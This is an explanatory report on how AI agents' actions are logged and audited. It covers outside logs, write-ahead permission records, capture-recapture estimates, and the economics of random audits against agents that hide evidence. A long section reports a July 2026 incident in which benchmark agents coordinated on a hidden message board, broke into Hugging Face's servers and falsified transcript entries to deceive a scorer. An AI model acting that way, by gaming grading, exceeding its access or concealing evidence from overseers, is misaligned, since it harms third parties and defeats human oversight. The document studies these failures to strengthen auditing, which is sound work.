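The outside log worked because the harness had no other way to reach the model or its surroundings. The mail gateway in the firm with the document agent has the same role if every external email has to go through it. Zhao recommends sending all consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control and having it write the second record.

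Dai and colleagues also tested their method in conditions closer to an audit, where the checker sees one unfamiliar log at a time. They fixed all the comparison rules before making 84 new runs, and then altered copies of 66 of the logs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations, and the only problems it flagged in the 84 unaltered logs were real gaps in SWE-agent's logs. An earlier test used logs in five formats for which the researchers had not yet written rules. The comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and adding more exceptions reduced the number of false alarms from 37 to one. An auditor working with an unfamiliar log format will therefore probably get false alarms until someone adapts the rules to it.

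Where the second record is made also limits what it can show. A log of model traffic does not contain the result of a run's last tool call, because that result never goes back to the model. It also records any false results that the harness sends to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test results into passing ones before they reached the model or the harness's log, so the record of model traffic contained the false results too. But the record of running programs included the exit code, which shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

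An operator that runs the outside log could rewrite it too. But the model's provider has its own copy of each exchange. The researchers retrieved all 708 copies from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the outside log byte for byte. Someone who obtains the provider's copies can therefore check what the model received and wrote without trusting the operator, but can't tell from them whether an order reached the supplier.

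The method also fails if the agent can connect to the outside without going through the logging program. Dai and colleagues blocked all other routes out of the network, and no connection that bypassed the program succeeded in the 84 runs. Many agents run with far fewer restrictions. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept text from the model without checking it, which can let an attacker run commands or send data out.

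The scan found security weaknesses in the six projects but did not measure whether anyone could audit them. Nian and colleagues treat the findings as a proxy for auditability, arguing that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The connection is weaker than that suggests, because a gateway can accurately log an email that an attacker caused to be sent. It is stronger for a tool that passes the model's text to a command line, because a command could then open a connection that avoids the gateway or edit a log file on the same machine.

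A checkpoint that every tool call must pass through adds little delay. The Aegis filter had a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for only 1% of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which component made each call, but not the full chain of agents that had passed the task along. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed both Aegis and the scanner, and that nobody has yet used these tools for a complete audit of a deployed system.

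### Refusing to act until a record exists

A gateway can lose entries when its database fails. In Shaw's example, an agent asks permission to issue a $450 refund. The control system allows it, the agent pays, and a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When the database restarts, its hash chain is valid but has no record of the refund.

The remedy is to store the record before the tool call runs. Shaw tested this in Oathpost, a control system that decides whether each tool call may run. Oathpost adds its decision to a hash chain in a database and waits until the entry is on disk before it replies to the agent's software. If it can't store the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision. If the agent is in strict mode, its software then refuses the tool call.

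The test consisted of 70 runs, five of them without any fault. In each of the others, Shaw disrupted one part of the system by crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting it for 20 seconds, or by filling its storage. The 13 kinds of fault affected the database, its network connection, the policy engine, the cache and Oathpost itself. A separate program listed every request and reply, and afterwards compared the list with the chain. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no reply. Every decision that reached the requester was in the chain exactly once.

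Shaw repeated the database crash with a common faster setting to show that the comparison could detect a loss. Under this setting, the database confirms an entry before it is on disk. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, so an auditor with only the chain would not have detected the losses.

The opposite error did occur. The chain contained 287 decisions for requests that never received a reply, and one for a request that received an error. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the agent's software would already have stopped waiting. In strict mode, none of those calls would have run. An entry recording permission for a $900 order therefore does not show that the agent placed it, and the auditor still has to look for the order in the supplier's or the bank's records.

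In another test, with 17,810 tool calls, no agent in strict mode acted without a recorded permission when the database, Oathpost or the cache crashed. But strict mode is off by default. Without it, the agent's software lets a call run when it gets no decision, and adds a note that there was none. During the cache crash, 65 such calls had both a decision in the chain and a note that there had been none.

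Strict mode makes the agent depend on its record-keeping. During most of the faults, Oathpost refused nearly all requests until the fault ended. These refusals do little harm to an agent that buys office supplies, but they could matter for one that has to respond to an emergency. The method also limits speed, because entries in the same chain have to wait for each other. One customer's agents could typically get 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% arriving within half a second. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second out of 30 requests.

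All these figures come from one laptop, and Shaw built both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The absence of losses is encouraging, but five runs for most kinds of fault are too few to establish a low failure rate. The test also assumed that every tool call went through Oathpost and that the operator was honest. An operator could still delete the newest entries before anyone outside held a checkpoint, or give the agent a second payment card that Oathpost did not control.

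### Estimating how many actions the logs missed

If the logs are incomplete, an auditor may still be able to estimate how many actions are missing from every log by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish in a lake, catch a second batch later, and count how many of the second batch have marks. An auditor compares two logs of an agent's actions in the same way, counting how many actions in the second log also appear in the first.

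Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 70, and 56 actions are in both:

```
in log A                    80
in log B                    70
in both                     56

in at least one log         80 + 70 - 56  =  94
estimated total             80 × 70 / 56  = 100
estimated in neither log    100 - 94      =   6
```

Log B contains 56 of the 80 actions in log A, or 70%. If log B also contains 70% of all the agent's actions, then the agent took 100 actions in total, since log B has 70 entries. The two logs together contain 94 of these, so about six are missing from both.

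This works only if log B is as likely to contain an action that log A missed as one that log A recorded. Suppose the agent took another 20 actions during a network failure that stopped both logs. The true total is now 120, but the three counts in the calculation don't change, so the estimate is still 100.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. Each run had three records: the agent software's reports of its own actions, access logs from the systems that received the tool calls, and a record of the final state of the environment and any outgoing messages. For 15 to 45 seconds in each run, Theodoro shut down the two programs that forwarded the first two logs, so both lost entries from the same period. A separate program counted every action, so the true total was known.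 On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the three records.

The calculation treated the first two logs as one list and the end-state record as the other. It produced an estimate and a 95% interval, which should contain the true count in about 95% of runs. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions.

Of the 300 planned runs, 23 failed checks that Theodoro had specified in advance. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 successes out of 300. The uncertainty around that figure extends below the 90% target, so Theodoro reports the target as "not shown" by this measure. The excluded runs seem to have failed for unrelated reasons. Most had timing problems, many of them while the test laptop was asleep or low on battery. Twenty still left full records, and the range contained the true count in 19 of those. But Theodoro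 looked into this only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test.

Without the end-state record, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The other two logs had stopped together, so they matched closely on the actions they recorded and gave little sign of the ones they had both missed. The end-state record had different gaps, because it missed actions that the agent later reversed or overwrote.

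### How the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro deleted entries from complete agent logs to find out when the method fails. In comparable tests without these problems, the range contained the true count about 95% of the time.

| Problem | How often the range contained the true count |
|---|---|
| The auditor matched entries by what the action did, without an exact identifier | 40% |
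| The agent ran many actions through one tool call, and no log listed them separately | 76% |
| A log lost all the entries from one such call together | 47% |
| The logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the end-state record could not show | 19% |
| The logs lost blocks of 12 actions at a time | 56% |

The first row is the result for agents managing computer infrastructure. The figure was 89% on back-office tasks, where the same matching method caused fewer errors. These errors arise because an agent may do the same thing twice. If log A contains one of two identical orders and log B contains the other, the auditor mistakes them for a single order recorded in both logs, and the estimate is too low.

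In the second row, the agent could use a tool that runs many operations in one script. Theodoro had predicted that the agent would use it for at most 30% of its actions, but it used it for 86%. The logs recorded the text of each script as a single call. Listing each scripted action separately brought the figure back to 95%, but the log must be able to do this.

When records are lost in blocks, the auditor can correct for this statistically by widening the range if sessions differ more than chance would explain. This also restored the figure to 95% in the same setting, though it made the range at least two and a half times as wide. The other problems in the table can't be corrected this way, because nothing in the result shows that they are present. In the fourth row, for example, the ranges were only slightly wider than usual. The auditor has to look for these problems in the system's design,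 by finding out which routes an action can take, how each log reaches storage and which logs could fail together.

The fourth row matters most when someone has a motive to hide particular actions. If an operator removes only the records of orders above $500, whether a record is missing depends on the action it describes, and the logs may still agree very well about the smaller orders. Invented entries are just as damaging. When Theodoro forged 5% of the entries in all three logs, the range never contained the true count. The method is therefore suited to accidental losses, and the replay test did not include an adversary.

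If one trusted component numbers every action, the auditor can look for missing numbers and may not need an estimate. This works well when records disappear independently and no action can avoid the counter. In a simulation where one in twenty actions bypassed the numbering gateway, a range based on the numbers contained the true count only 0.2% of the time. A capture-recapture range contained it 93% of the time, because other records included some of the actions the gateway missed.

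Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions. If six purchases are missing, the auditor has a strong reason to doubt that the log is complete, but still doesn't know whether any of the six exceeded $500.

### When the logs are gone

Sometimes only the agents' output survives, such as a report or an email copied into another system. Nian and colleagues describe a way to work out which agent wrote each part. Their method uses secret keys to slightly change the probabilities with which each agent chooses its words. This leaves a statistical pattern in the text that an auditor with the keys can look for.

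In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' contributions, with a similarity score above 0.9 out of 1. Correct attribution fell to between 22% and 24% in a test that removed all labels identifying the agents. The comparison methods reached at most 4%.

The operator has to install the method before the agents write anything, so it cannot recover an ordinary log that is already lost. It also provides less information than a log would. Nian and colleagues state that it cannot check compliance with a policy or repair altered records. For tx-31, the email whose grant log was destroyed in a storage migration, a pattern in the text might show which agent wrote the message, but not whether anyone had approved it. The method could be more useful for the fourth email in state E, which came from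 a shared account. Finding the agent's pattern in that email would be evidence that the agent wrote the text, although a person could still have copied and sent it.

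## Agents that hide evidence

Theodoro's method suits logs that lose entries by accident. An operator may also remove entries on purpose, and so may an agent whose training rewarded it for passing checks of its records. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses the economics of law enforcement to work out when random audits deter an agent that can hide what it did. The paper applies its results to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Three outside researchers later examined those agents' records, some of which the agents had falsified.

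### The provider, the agent and the audit lottery

The model has two players, a provider and an agent. The provider trains the agent and writes its objective, and so decides what the agent gains by succeeding and loses when an audit catches it. The provider moves first, setting the penalties and committing to a lottery that determines how it will evaluate each run, for example whether to audit it at all. The agent knows these rules. It chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one and, if it takes the unauthorised one, decides how much effort to put into hiding it. It might rewrite a command history, carry out one step in a part of the system that keeps fewer logs, or present a record of actions it did not take. The provider then examines the remaining evidence and applies the penalty.

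In his 1968 work on crime, the economist Gary Becker argued that people obey a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain, so a large penalty allows the authorities to inspect rarely. Large fines have limits with people, who can't pay more than they own and want compensation for the risk of being fined. These limits disappear when a provider trains an AI agent, because it can set a penalty of any size for a violation. But the provider still has to find the violation, using evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

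Gans and Holden show that rare random audits deter every type of agent, whatever its gains and costs, under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to hide it. The agent must be unable to learn the result of the random draw before it acts. The penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward.

### A simplified numerical case

The numbers in this example are simplified and do not come from the paper. An agent can stop honestly and earn nothing, or cheat and earn 10 points. If an audit finds the cheating, the agent loses the 10 points and receives a penalty.

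Suppose first that the agent cannot hide evidence. If the provider audits 10% of runs, an agent that cheats gains 10 points nine times in ten and is fined one time in ten, so it loses points on average if the fine is above 90 points. At an audit rate of 5%, the fine has to exceed 190 points. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the same rule for a party that lets a checker see a random sample of its private records. The sanction must be at least nine times the gain at a 10% rate and nineteen times at 5%.

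Now suppose the agent can spend 2 points to hide its cheating, so that an audit finds it only one time in ten. The fine for being caught is 10 points.

| Audit rate | Expected points from cheating openly | Expected points from cheating and hiding | Agent's best choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 7.8 | Cheat openly | 10% |
| 30% | 4.0 | 7.4 | Cheat and hide | 3% |
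| 50% | 0.0 | 7.0 | Cheat and hide | 5% |

When the provider raises its audits from 10% to 30% of runs, the agent keeps cheating and the chance of catching it falls from 10% to 3%. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still cheat hide more evidence, and the chance of catching one of them can fall. The harm such an agent does to third parties can also rise. A provider that finds fewer violations after increasing its audits therefore cannot tell from this alone whether the agents are behaving better.

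A larger fine still works in this case. Gans and Holden calculate a threshold for each way of cheating by dividing its net gain by the chance that an audit would still find it. The audit rate must be at least the largest threshold divided by the total penalty, which here is the fine plus the 10 points the agent forfeits:

```
cheating openly         10 / 1.0        =  10
cheating and hiding     (10 - 2) / 0.1  =  80

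audit rate needed       80 / total penalty
with a penalty of 800   80 / 800        =  10%
with a penalty of 8,000 80 / 8,000      =   1%
```

If the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 2 points, the divisor is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it. The agent keeps 8 points however often the provider audits and however large the fine is. To change this, the provider could offer more than 8 points for stopping honestly, make the agent lose more than 10 points by erasing evidence, or move the record to a place the agent cannot reach.

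### When the agent can learn the draw

Suppose instead that the evidence survives, but the agent can spend 3 points to find out in advance whether the provider will audit its run. It then cheats only when there will be no audit. At an audit rate of 10%, it earns 10 points in 90% of runs, which averages 9 points per run, or 6 after subtracting the 3 spent. Raising the fine makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. The provider would have to audit at least 70% of runs to make finding out not worth the 3 points.

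Gans and Holden regard rare audits with severe penalties as the most vulnerable to agents that investigate the audit lottery. In tests reported in *Blindfold* (2026), an older model told to hold back when it saw signs of an audit broke the rules in 14.6% of audited cases and 22.1% of unaudited ones, so the audits understated how often it broke the rules.

Secret retries have a similar effect. If a party can repeat the draw that decides whether it is audited and keep the result it likes, an audit catches it only when every draw selects it. *Verifiable Random Sampling* calculates that with a 10% audit rate and five hidden attempts, the sanction would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain to deter cheating.

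### Tasks with no honest solution

An agent has the strongest incentive to cheat when no authorised action can complete its task. If stopping earns nothing, cheating takes no effort, and the only penalty is losing the reward for the task, then cheating has a higher expected reward than stopping unless the provider is certain to catch it, in which case the two are equal. In the numerical case, an agent facing a 90% audit rate and no fine would still expect to earn a point by cheating.

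*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of how training changes an agent's habits. In its worked example, 30% of tasks are unsolvable, and attempting to cheat and hiding it together take less effort than honest work. Once the developer penalizes cheating, the agent learns to work honestly on the solvable tasks and to hide its cheating on the unsolvable ones. If the developer also rewards the agent enough for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable, it learns to do so instead of cheating. A check with a standard learning algorithm gave the same outcomes, but only for an agent that knows which tasks it can solve.

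A low fine for agents that report their own violations encourages disclosure, but it also deters violations less. When no single fine can do both, Gans and Holden propose a separate penalty for continuing after the violation. This works only if the agent loses enough by continuing without leaving evidence and the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary.

### How well the model fits trained agents

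Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the lottery correctly, but they acknowledge that a penalty in the training objective may not change how an agent ranks its actions. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same expected fine, frequent audits with small fines worked better in training than rare audits with large ones. Auditing 2% of outputs with a fine of 50 raised the model's win rate only from 0.666 to 0.672, although it halved the paper's index of reward capture. Rare audits may work less well because a model learns little from a penalty it meets once in fifty attempts.

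The same experiments compared random audits with audits of the outputs that looked most suspicious. For the same number of audits, the two were about equally effective. Targeted audits, unlike random ones, were triggered by a threshold that the model could try to stay below. Slightly more outputs fell just below this threshold when audits were targeted, as one would expect if the model had learned where it was.

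### The attack on Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well agents can break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and return a string of characters called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets.

The main account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal software repository. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The investigators attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and the other 5% to the publicly available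 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

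This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Many runs ended abruptly early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

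Gans and Holden consider only one of their three conditions met in this case, because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. The agents expected disqualification at worst, so they risked losing only the credit for a task that many of them could not complete anyway. Those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. And because OpenAI had decided in advance how the grader would work, the agents could benefit from finding out.

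This explains a good deal, but the model describes an agent that pursues its own score, and many of these agents took risks for others. Some deliberately damaged their own runs in experiments that could help only the other agents on the board. One with a large remaining budget first objected to ending its run for such an experiment, then agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero". That agent fits the model because it thought it had already been disqualified, but the investigators also found agents that shared useful discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Penalizing only the agent that is caught may be less effective at deterring a group like this.

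### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited the investigators back twice, and they spent six days there.

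The investigators received two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries because agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times.

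They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they used about $400,000 worth. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators could not tell directly from them which agent had discovered something first. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running a command that displays it, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested this method by hiding known times one by one and predicting each from the known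 times around it. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by a few minutes at most.

### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly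 30% of the activity. The test works for the same reason as a financial auditor's test of completeness: the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events.

OpenAI had at first declined to assemble a fuller set of transcripts because of the time it would take, and the investigators had been ready to publish with a clear statement of the gap. After the test, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These were all the ExploitGym transcripts from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. An outsider can work out what a simple rule like this would miss, which is much harder when transcripts are selected for signs of intrusion.

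The investigators then drew another 100 messages from the same week. They had an AI agent search the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each message, and it found the action for 93. They believe it also identified the writer of six more without finding the action. In some of these cases, the message was written after the transcript ended, or during a period that was lost when the system running the agent reset. The writer of one message remained unknown.

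METR concludes that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is statistically consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, suggested that the resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which fits the result.

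The test can detect missing transcripts only for agents that posted on this board. Agents also communicated in other parts of the repository and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages within the repository, which the investigators consider plausible but did not check carefully. They had no similar figure for messages outside the repository, though their searches suggested that these were a small minority. Both records also came from OpenAI, and tracing messages from one to the other could not have revealed an agent missing from both.

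There are far fewer records from the weeks before the attack. Agents had gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June and were leaving messages there. On 6 July, after their activity caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

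### Falsified entries in the transcripts

The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and wanted to deceive it, so many looked for ways to change the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in changing them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the scorer, never a human reader.

The investigators found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the total. Where this happened, the transcript does not accurately show what the agent ran or what came back. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some falsifications that the investigators knew about from other evidence. They discovered the falsification only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed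 it, so a report published after the second visit would have lacked one of the investigation's most important findings.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files they could access. This had no effect on the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Several agents worked this out, and one reasoned that the file it could change was "Not source of truth". The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier part of its real transcript. The steps agents took to prepare the falsified tool calls remained visible there.

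*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the same incident as the behaviour of a large population of agents and also concludes that detection requires records the agents cannot reach. It notes that a separate experiment on research agents led to the same recommendation, although that experiment did not test the model's explanation. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that agents in recent incidents have been fairly bad at hiding and left plenty of evidence, but still recommends treating transcripts as untrusted and protecting the systems that record them as critical infrastructure.

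### What the investigators could not rule out

Besides the small, obvious falsifications, the investigators looked for subtler ones and found none. They argue that if agents had learned to erase all trace of their tampering, there would probably also be cases of intermediate skill. They acknowledge that sufficiently good tampering might be undetectable from a transcript.

The timing of the copies adds some doubt. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that ran the repository by 19 July, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, since agents had little reason to and none of the earlier attempts in the transcripts had succeeded. But the investigators had no transcripts from those later days, and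 for that reason they also could not rule out later changes to the transcripts.

The other main weakness was the reliance on agents to read the transcripts. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their summaries could also understate bad behaviour. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description, but the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

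GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) calls the investigation remarkably thorough and presents its reliance on AI as the only practical way to get through so much text. Findings based on counting or tracing specific messages are easier to check than findings about motives, which depend on how a model interpreted the agents' reasoning. The finding that 97 out of 100 agents were interested in the scorer is about motives, and the investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications behind it in detail.

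### OpenAI's account and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' work, so where the two accounts agree, they do not independently confirm each other. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and their agreement did not include checking it. OpenAI's statements also cover a longer period. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and breaking further into its systems after 13 July.

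| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July | The board and the transcripts |
| The transcripts contain a little over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July | The investigators' test with 100 messages |
| OpenAI removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI's assurance; the investigators saw no sign of removals |
| No critical steps are missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's assurance |
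| Agents used such boards in training from May | OpenAI's talk and conversations with its researchers |
| Agents broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July | OpenAI's talk |

One criticism of the investigation is that OpenAI, the audited party, set its terms. OpenAI chose the dates and the data, and it could remove any non-public information from the published text. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

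These exclusions limit what the public can conclude about responsibility. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that describing the agents as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. The investigators could examine one of those conditions, the benchmark with impossible tasks, because OpenAI had asked for that question to be added, but they could not assess the safeguards that should have contained the agents.

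The terms gave readers some protection. The investigators could describe the scope of the agreement, and a statement at the top of the report tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything important without the text saying so. According to the statement, it did not. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators changed some of both. They write that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can check their reasoning about the published figures but can't repeat the analysis, because the transcripts remain with OpenAI.

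The investigators nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and raised their limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also helped show how incomplete its first selection of transcripts was. Singh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees.

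## How much access outside auditors get

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to outside evaluators, and what the evaluators can find out depends on the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes one example in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in models.

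The two sides had to settle several separate questions:

| Question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Which records? | Some of the alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, and safety documents |
| Who decides? | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it |
| Raw or summarised? | Raw reasoning text from a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI |
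| For how long? | Six weeks |
| With what right to copy and query? | Work on site, on OpenAI's devices, with some of Transluce's own tools and tests |
| With what right to publish? | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes. Even so, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

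### When the audited party selects the records

Suppose a firm's agent completed 1,000 runs last month and broke a rule in 20 of them. An auditor who draws 100 transcripts at random has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one violation, but if the firm picks the 100, it can leave out all 20 violations.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence when the firm has picked it. If an auditor draws 100 of 1,000 transcripts at random and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the runs broke the rule. If the firm chose those 100, all of the other 900 could still contain violations.

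Other generous terms don't make up for seeing only 100 of the 1,000 runs. An auditor with the raw text and a year to study it would still know nothing about the other 900. A right to search helps only if it covers all the records. A right to publish could even do harm, because the public would see 100 clean transcripts with an independent auditor's name attached.

A company that chooses which records auditors see can mislead them without intending to. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators left out most of the activity. A company may also influence who reads the records. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

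*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every record an audit relies on should carry a statement of its scope, covering whether the observation finished, which population the record comes from, and what its maker left out and why. In one example, a service stored fingerprints of web pages. For 74 addresses it had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its upper limit, so it had probably fingerprinted only the first part of each page. Those fingerprints could be correct and properly signed but still mislead anyone who assumed they covered the whole page.

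An auditor who relies on a firm's scope statement has to trust the firm to report the scope accurately. Sampling transcripts at random also depends on the firm, because the auditor needs a list of all the runs and the firm writes that list. If the firm rents its model from another company, the auditor can compare the list with that company's copies of each exchange. This check isn't available for OpenAI's own agents, because OpenAI is also the model provider.

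Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have altered it unnoticed. An agent's own account gets 0, and a log the provider controls gets 1. A record gets 2 if an outsider holds its Merkle root, and 3 if protected hardware attests to the software that produced it. Two further grades cover who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the agent under audit. The audit gets the lowest of the three grades. An audit based on raw transcripts from the company's servers would therefore get at most 1, even if the auditor worked on site and could read every transcript.

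### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rank audits by how much confidence they justify.

AAL-1 was the best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all these companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. It calls for more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by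 the company large enough to matter.

Outside auditors' access should be proportional to the level and scope of the audit. For Brundage and colleagues, this access includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want audits to continue over time, because a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

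A company could reach AAL-2 largely by giving auditors more access. But according to Zhao's coverage result, an auditor cannot confirm that records are complete if only the company writes them, even with permission to read them all. To rule out deception, as AAL-4 requires, an auditor would therefore seem to need some records that the company cannot influence.

### What METR received and what it asks for

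In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether those agents could have started a rogue deployment, a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

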